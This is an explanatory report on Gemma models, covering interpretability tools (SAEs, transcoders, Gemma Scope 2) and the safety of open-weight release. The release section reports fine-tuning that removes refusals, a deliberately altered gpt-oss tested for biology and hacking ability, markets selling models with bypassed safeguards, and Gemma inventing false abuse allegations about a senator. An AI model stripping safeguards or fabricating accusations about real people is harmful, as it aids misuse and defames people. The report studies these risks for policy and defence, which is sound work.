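SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one latent separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, but it turned out to represent question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team corrected this and other accidental differences between the datasets before the final comparison. These corrections also helped the linear probe, so the result slightly understates the value of SAEs.

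Even this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect flaws in datasets about as well as SAEs could, and that SAEs did not beat ordinary probes across a wide range of classification tasks. They write in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that several promising results for SAEs disappeared once they found a strong enough baseline.

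These comparisons favor linear probes in one respect, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labeled examples of it. An SAE needs no labels, so it could in principle reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Smith and colleagues still considered SAEs useful for exploring unexplained behavior. But they concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, that the field had probably invested too much in them, and that their team should give less priority to improving them.

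### What interpretability scores measure

It is also hard to tell whether an SAE has found concepts that the model uses. In a standard automated check, a language model describes a latent from examples of text that activate it. A language model then uses the description to predict where else the latent will be active. Accurate predictions give the latent a high interpretability score.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on Pythia, a family of open research models, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. The scores were often similar, especially for the larger models. A random network has learned nothing, so a high score alone cannot show that a latent belongs to a learned computation.

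Latents from random networks tended to respond to one particular token at every depth, while those in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The automated score doesn't capture this difference because a description like "active on the word *the*" is easy to check.

SAEs also have little advantage over neurons on this score. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope's latents averaged 0.78, while the model's own neurons averaged 0.71, or 0.77 when the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons for each token. One of the researchers also examined 50 latents and 50 neurons without knowing which were which, and found no clear meaning in 35 of the latents and 36 of the neurons.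 This is a small sample judged by one person, but it agrees with the automated scores.

### Gemma Scope 2 and transcoders

Google DeepMind nevertheless released a much larger set of tools on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) puts the total at over 1 trillion parameters and about 110 petabytes of stored data. The tools cover the pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of every Gemma 3 size from 1B to 27B, plus a 270M model that Google added after the original launch. This time the team adapted the SAEs for the instruction-tuned models using those models' real answers to users' prompts.

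The release was consistent with the team's change of priorities, because using SAEs is different from trying to improve them. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team had deprioritized fundamental research on such tools but hoped they would still be useful to others. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, were encouraged by outsiders' research using the first release. They were less interested in new SAE designs than in debugging strange behavior and tracing computations that run through several layers.

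An SAE is poorly suited to tracing computations, because it describes the activations at one point and not the step that produced them. A transcoder approximates the step itself. It takes the input $\mathbf{x}$ of a feed-forward block and predicts the block's output $\mathbf{y}$ through a small number of active latents. In the version that Google recommends,

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{skip}}\,\mathbf{x},$$

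and training reduces the squared difference between $\mathbf{y}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ while limiting the number of active latents. The last term handles whatever part of the block's computation is linear, so the latents only have to account for the rest.

If researchers hold the model's attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder latent on a later one becomes linear. They can then calculate how much each latent contributed to later ones and draw a graph from the prompt to the output. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, did this for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, using other transcoders. Given the words "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14B model continued with "an". In the graph, latents for "accountant" were already active before the model produced "an", and they contributed to its choice of "an" over "a". When the researchers set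 latents of this kind to zero, the models became less likely to choose "an" correctly, which is good evidence that the latents helped cause the choice.

Gemma Scope 2 has transcoders for every layer. For the 270M and 1B models, it also has cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several layers. In the team's tests, these produced simpler graphs than single-layer transcoders, but they need a lot of computing resources because their number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers.

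### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

A graph like this is only as trustworthy as its latents, and many of them closely match individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, studied 13 open transcoders, including some from Gemma Scope 2. They compared each latent's input and output directions with those of the model's neurons using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a latent as a "neuron feature" if its input and output similarities to the same neuron both exceeded about 0.6 or 0.7.

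These near-copies were rare in Gemma 3's early layers. In the late layers, they made up 6% of the dictionary for the 1B model and 37% for the 27B, but they were active so often that they accounted for 58% and 83% of all latent activity, respectively.

This seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues, who found that only 3.2% of the latents in a Gemma Scope transcoder matched a neuron. But they studied one middle layer of a small model, required a similarity of 0.9 for a match, and counted every latent equally, however rarely it was active. In both papers, most latents in a dictionary are not copies of neurons, and neither paper establishes what those latents represent.

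Shabalin and Piotrowski have evidence that many transcoder latents are artifacts. On Gemma 3 4B, they measured how a small change in a block's input affects its output, and compared this with the same measurement for a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder. The similarity was only about 0.3, both for the full transcoder and for just the latents that were near-copies of neurons. All the other latents together reached about 0.05. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. In most configurations, more than half of the latents that appeared in both were near-copies of neurons.

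The second experiment is weaker evidence about Gemma Scope 2. It used transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents active, whereas Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU. The researchers acknowledge that JumpReLU transcoders have many recurring latents that are not near-copies, and they did not analyze these latents.

Transcoder latents also detect some phrases that neurons don't. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the researchers picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the latent contained the phrase in 76% of cases, compared with close to zero for the neuron. Neurons are also hard to interpret at moderate activation, and only their strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder's latents.

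Earlier research had found latents in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that track a character's position within a line, which helps the model predict when the line will break. In one case study, Shabalin and Piotrowski used Gemma Scope 2 to look for the same mechanism in Gemma 3 4B and found eight clear examples in layer 20. Seven closely followed the activity of a single neuron, so a researcher could have found most of the mechanism by looking at individual neurons, without a transcoder.

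### Changes during fine-tuning

Researchers have also used Gemma Scope 2 to study what fine-tuning changes inside a model. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned four copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, each on a different task. Three copies trained on 2,000 examples and the tool-use copy on 50. He then ran the same held-out texts through the model before and after training. He compared the raw activations, and also the latents that an unchanged Gemma Scope 2 SAE computed from them. These are the cosine similarities at the end of training, in an early layer (7) and a late one (22):

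| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference between sentences | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Math word problems | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The raw activations barely seem to change, while the latents change a great deal. Chopra concludes that fine-tuning rewrites specific concepts that comparing raw activations does not reveal. That is plausible, but when two vectors of equal length have a similarity of 0.96, the difference between them is still 28% as long as either one. A change of that size in almost any direction could push some latents across their thresholds, so the drop in latent similarity does not by itself show that the affected concepts are related to the task.

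To identify the concepts, Chopra found the main directions in which the activations had moved, shifted the original activations along each one, and recorded which latents switched on or off. A language model then sorted published descriptions of those latents into categories such as reasoning, code and safety. Fine-tuning on each task also affected latents that seemed unrelated to it, which suggests that even narrow fine-tuning has side effects.

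Chopra also reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests affects early layers more than other kinds of fine-tuning do. In layer 7, refusal training produced three directions that disturbed unusually many latents, while each of the other tasks produced one. But the latents in that layer changed slightly less overall after refusal training than after training on inference or math. The claim about early layers is tentative because it is based on one small model and such low counts.

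## What protection remains once anyone can change the weights?

Gemma's refusals come from training, so further training can remove them. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried this on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, before its release. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. Researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite many papers in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such methods.

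When Google released the first Gemma in 2024, it acknowledged that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes. It offered developers safety tools, set licence terms and argued that the release would add very little risk.

### ShieldGemma

ShieldGemma is a set of classifiers that judge whether a user's prompt or a model's answer breaks a content policy. A developer can use one to block harmful prompts before they reach a chatbot, or harmful answers before they reach the user. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (*ShieldGemma*, 2024) made them by fine-tuning the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. They trained the classifiers on six kinds of harm but reported separate results for only four: sexually explicit content, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech.

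The classifier receives a text, one policy (such as a ban on hate speech) and the question of whether the text violates it. The score depends on how likely the model is to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No":

$$s = \frac{p_Y^{1/T} + \alpha}{p_Y^{1/T} + p_N^{1/T} + 2\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the score, $p_Y$ and $p_N$ are the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No", and $T$ and $\alpha$ are settings that control how close the score is to 0.5, which means undecided. The team used $T = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. With those settings, if the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 would lower it to 0.70. Developers choose the score at which to block a text, so a children's app can be stricter than a tool for crime novelists.

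Real conversations contain few harmful examples, so the team generated most of its data. Gemini listed harmful topics and everyday formats such as emails and tweets, and a model then wrote prompts that combined them. For example, combining chefs, stereotypes and a report produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. This produced 100,000 examples, half of them prompts alone and half prompts with answers. The team then had one model criticize batches of examples and another write 20,000 new ones that were more varied or more difficult. It also added 14,000 examples from a public Anthropic dataset.

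To reduce human labeling, the team kept only 15,000 of these. It grouped similar examples and mostly chose those where the first Gemma model's predictions were least certain. Three people labeled each example, and the team used the majority label. It trained on 10,500 examples and set aside 4,500 for testing. It also added copies of training examples that swapped one identity group for another but had the same label, so that the classifier would treat groups alike.

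The main measure of success was AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. Blocking at a lower score raises recall but usually lowers precision. AU-PRC summarizes this trade-off over every possible threshold. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scoring gives roughly the share of harmful texts in the test. F1 combines precision and recall at a single threshold. These are the results on two public benchmarks:

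| | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | OpenAI Moderation, AU-PRC | ToxicChat, F1 | ToxicChat, AU-PRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.907 | 0.694 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 7B | 0.758 | 0.847 | 0.616 | 0.626 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.721 | none | 0.708 | none |

ShieldGemma's average AU-PRC is 10.8 points higher than that of Llama Guard, Meta's classifier. The paper's abstract also reports a 4.3% gain over WildGuard, another open classifier. That figure is the difference in average F1, though the abstract's wording suggests AU-PRC. The comparison uses F1 because WildGuard gives only a yes or no. The whole gain comes from the OpenAI benchmark, and WildGuard did slightly better on ToxicChat. The comparison also favors ShieldGemma, because the team reported ShieldGemma's F1 at the best threshold and WildGuard has no threshold to adjust.

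Google followed this with *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a 4B image classifier built on Gemma 3. It covers sexually explicit, dangerous and violent images, and developers can also write their own policies. Gemini labeled the training images. Some came from prompts that the first ShieldGemma had misclassified, to add borderline cases to the training data.

On Google's own test images, ShieldGemma 2 had an F1 of 88.6% for sexually explicit content, compared with 80.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. On a public dataset that Google relabeled to fit its policies, ShieldGemma 2 scored 64.2% and GPT-4o mini 57.1%. The drop suggests that ShieldGemma 2 works less well on images from outside Google's own pipeline. It also isn't designed to catch a harmless picture made harmful by the words written on it.

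These classifiers only help when the person running the model chooses to use them. A company with a public chatbot has good reason to use them, because its users may include children or people trying to misuse the service. Someone who wants harmful output from their own copy of Gemma can leave ShieldGemma out, since it is a separate download and Gemma runs without it.

### Terms of use

Google's licence applies to malicious users too, at least on paper. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, ban every use listed in the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, including malware, phishing, defamation, sexually explicit content and attempts to get around safety filters. Anyone who shares Gemma, a modified version, or a model trained on Gemma's outputs to behave like it must pass these restrictions on in an enforceable agreement.

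If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot remotely restrict a copy of Gemma on an offline computer. In practice, Google would have to identify whoever broke the terms and take them to court. That threat can deter an identifiable company with assets, but it does little to deter an anonymous criminal.

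For models on its own servers, Google enforces its rules with automated systems and human reviewers, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

Google dropped the special terms with Gemma 4, the first Gemma release under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not ban particular uses (*Gemma 4*, 2026). It wanted developers to build on the models without having to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". People who run Gemma 4 on Google's servers through its API must still follow the company's service terms and use policy, according to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *GEMMA API. Important question*.

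The change in terms probably reduced safety very little, because the people most likely to do serious harm were the least likely to obey the old terms. But it removed one basis for action against businesses that openly offer versions of Gemma without refusals. For Gemma 4, Google would have to rely on ordinary law against them.

### The withdrawal from AI Studio

In autumn 2025, Google withdrew Gemma from one of its websites, which did not affect copies people had already downloaded. The dispute began at a Senate hearing, where Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, questioned a Google representative. Gemma had generated fake news articles linking her and the activist Robby Starbuck to false allegations of child abuse. Blackburn then found that Gemma produced links to fake articles when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. She wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar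 Pichai, demanding an explanation.

On 31 October, Google announced that it would remove Gemma from AI Studio, a website for trying out its models, "to prevent confusion", VentureBeat reported. TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter* quotes Google as saying that AI Studio was a tool for developers. Non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions there, a use Google said it had never intended. Developers could still use the model through the API.

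The weights stayed available too. Her office published Senator Marsha Blackburn's second letter, dated 21 November, in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025). She objected that removing the model from AI Studio had not contained it, because developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. By her account, Google had replied that all language models produce such fabrications and that the removal was a sufficient remedy.

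Blackburn also pointed out that Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question, and concluded that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build. This is a fair criticism of AI Studio, where Google ran the service and could have added protections, but it is less convincing for the weights. If Gemini answers better because it is larger, or because of checks on Google's servers, Google cannot simply put the same protection into a small model that people download.

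ShieldGemma would not have been a reliable fix either, because it checks whether text breaks a content policy, not whether it is true. Blackburn wanted Google to shut its models down until it could control them, but that was no longer possible for Gemma.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start may be a more durable safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training documents for words associated with biological threats. In one version, they removed every document with at least two such words, about 8% of the main training set. In another, a classifier rechecked some of these documents for the last stage of training, so that harmless biology could stay in. The filtering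 took less than 1% of the training compute.

The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics but did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. This makes sense because a model trained to refuse still has the knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn it.

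But filtering doesn't prevent a model from using dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt or a search tool retrieves. None of the defenses tested withstood a combination of fine-tuning and retrieval. The models tested were also fairly weak, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing information by itself.

OpenAI's result was less encouraging. It had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as a comparable OpenAI model without this reduction. The two results are compatible, because a model can still learn a fact after half the documents containing it are removed, but not after all of them are. Google also filtered Gemma's training data for safety, but its reports on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 don't show whether the effect of this filtering survives fine-tuning.

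### Testing a deliberately altered model

If safeguards can fail, a developer can still test how dangerous the model would be without them, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover how a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had millions of dollars to spend on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the larger model's refusals, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking.

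On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the human expert baseline. A low score can therefore reflect refusals rather than a lack of knowledge. Google reported results only for Gemma models with their refusals intact, so its scores may understate what the models know. This effect may be smaller for the multiple-choice questions Google used, which a model is less likely to refuse.

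The altered gpt-oss was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored below o3, an OpenAI model whose weights are not public, on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests. In outside tests it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1. The extra training in hacking barely helped, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

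OpenAI concluded that even the altered model stayed below "High", the company's threshold for a significant increase in the risk of severe harm, and released the weights. The researchers acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get further. Even so, OpenAI measured what its own model could do after a serious attempt to misuse it. Google left that question open for Gemma 3, whose safety it inferred from tests of stronger models.

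### The marginal-risk argument

Google justified releasing Gemma mainly by arguing that it added little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people can already do. It expected each of the first three generations to have a "negligible effect" on overall risk. For the first Gemma, it argued that people already had access to larger systems. For Gemma 2, it cited the number of "larger and more powerful open models", and for Gemma 3, "larger powerful open models", which a criminal could download instead if Google withheld Gemma.

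The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on technology policy, also used marginal risk as its standard in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if they grew.

Google's argument depends on stronger open models being available, and by one measure this was doubtful for Gemma 2. In a Chatbot Arena table that the Gemma team published in summer 2024, four open models rank above Gemma 2 27B (two versions of Llama 3.1, Athene 70B and an update of DeepSeek-V2), but all four came out after it. Gemma 3 27B also ranked near the top of open models at its launch. Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's preferences, which are a poor guide to dangerous abilities, so open models with stronger dangerous abilities may well have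 existed. But Google compared Gemma 2 only with its own models in its published hacking and self-proliferation results, so they don't show whether any did.

A larger model is also an imperfect substitute for a small one. The best open models of the time needed expensive servers, whereas a compressed Gemma 3 27B fits on a consumer graphics card. A criminal with money could rent a server, but one who wants to work cheaply and privately might prefer Gemma. Google worked hard to make small models better for their size, which helps malicious users as well as legitimate ones.

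The biggest weakness of the marginal-risk argument is that every developer can use it. Suppose each new release is only 3% more capable than the best open model before it. Each developer can call its contribution negligible, yet after ten releases the best open model is 34% more capable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets absolute thresholds, but its exception for models that match widely available ones is also based on marginal risk.

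Google said it had received no reports of malicious use by the time it released Gemma 2, and it said the same for Gemma 3. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because Google cannot see what people do with their own copies, and people who misuse the models have no reason to report it.

### The benefits of release

Open weights also have large benefits, so the case for releasing them doesn't depend only on the marginal-risk argument. Outsiders could not have done most of the interpretability research on Gemma without access to the model's activations. Hospitals and law firms can run Gemma on their own machines and keep confidential data there. Small companies can adapt it without training a model from scratch or depending on one supplier. Google's examples of Gemma's use include a project for India's 22 official languages and the automation of state licensing in Ukraine. By April 2026,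 people had downloaded Gemma models over 400 million times and made more than 100,000 variants.

Google cannot recall the weights, which also helps developers and researchers. When Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, developers with their own copies could keep working. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, which is often impossible with a hosted one.

### Misuse of open models in 2026

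For models as weak as Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, these benefits probably outweighed the risks, but that can change as open models improve. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the hacking abilities of the leading closed models, and that underground markets were selling models with bypassed safeguards. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* argues that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. They can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

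In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is evidence about open models in general, not about Gemma.

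The agency also found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. The attacks had still become faster, cheaper and more persistent, so models can add to the harm without giving anyone a new ability. A narrow view of marginal risk would miss this, as would a comparison of what the best models can do. It matters most for small models that are cheap to run.
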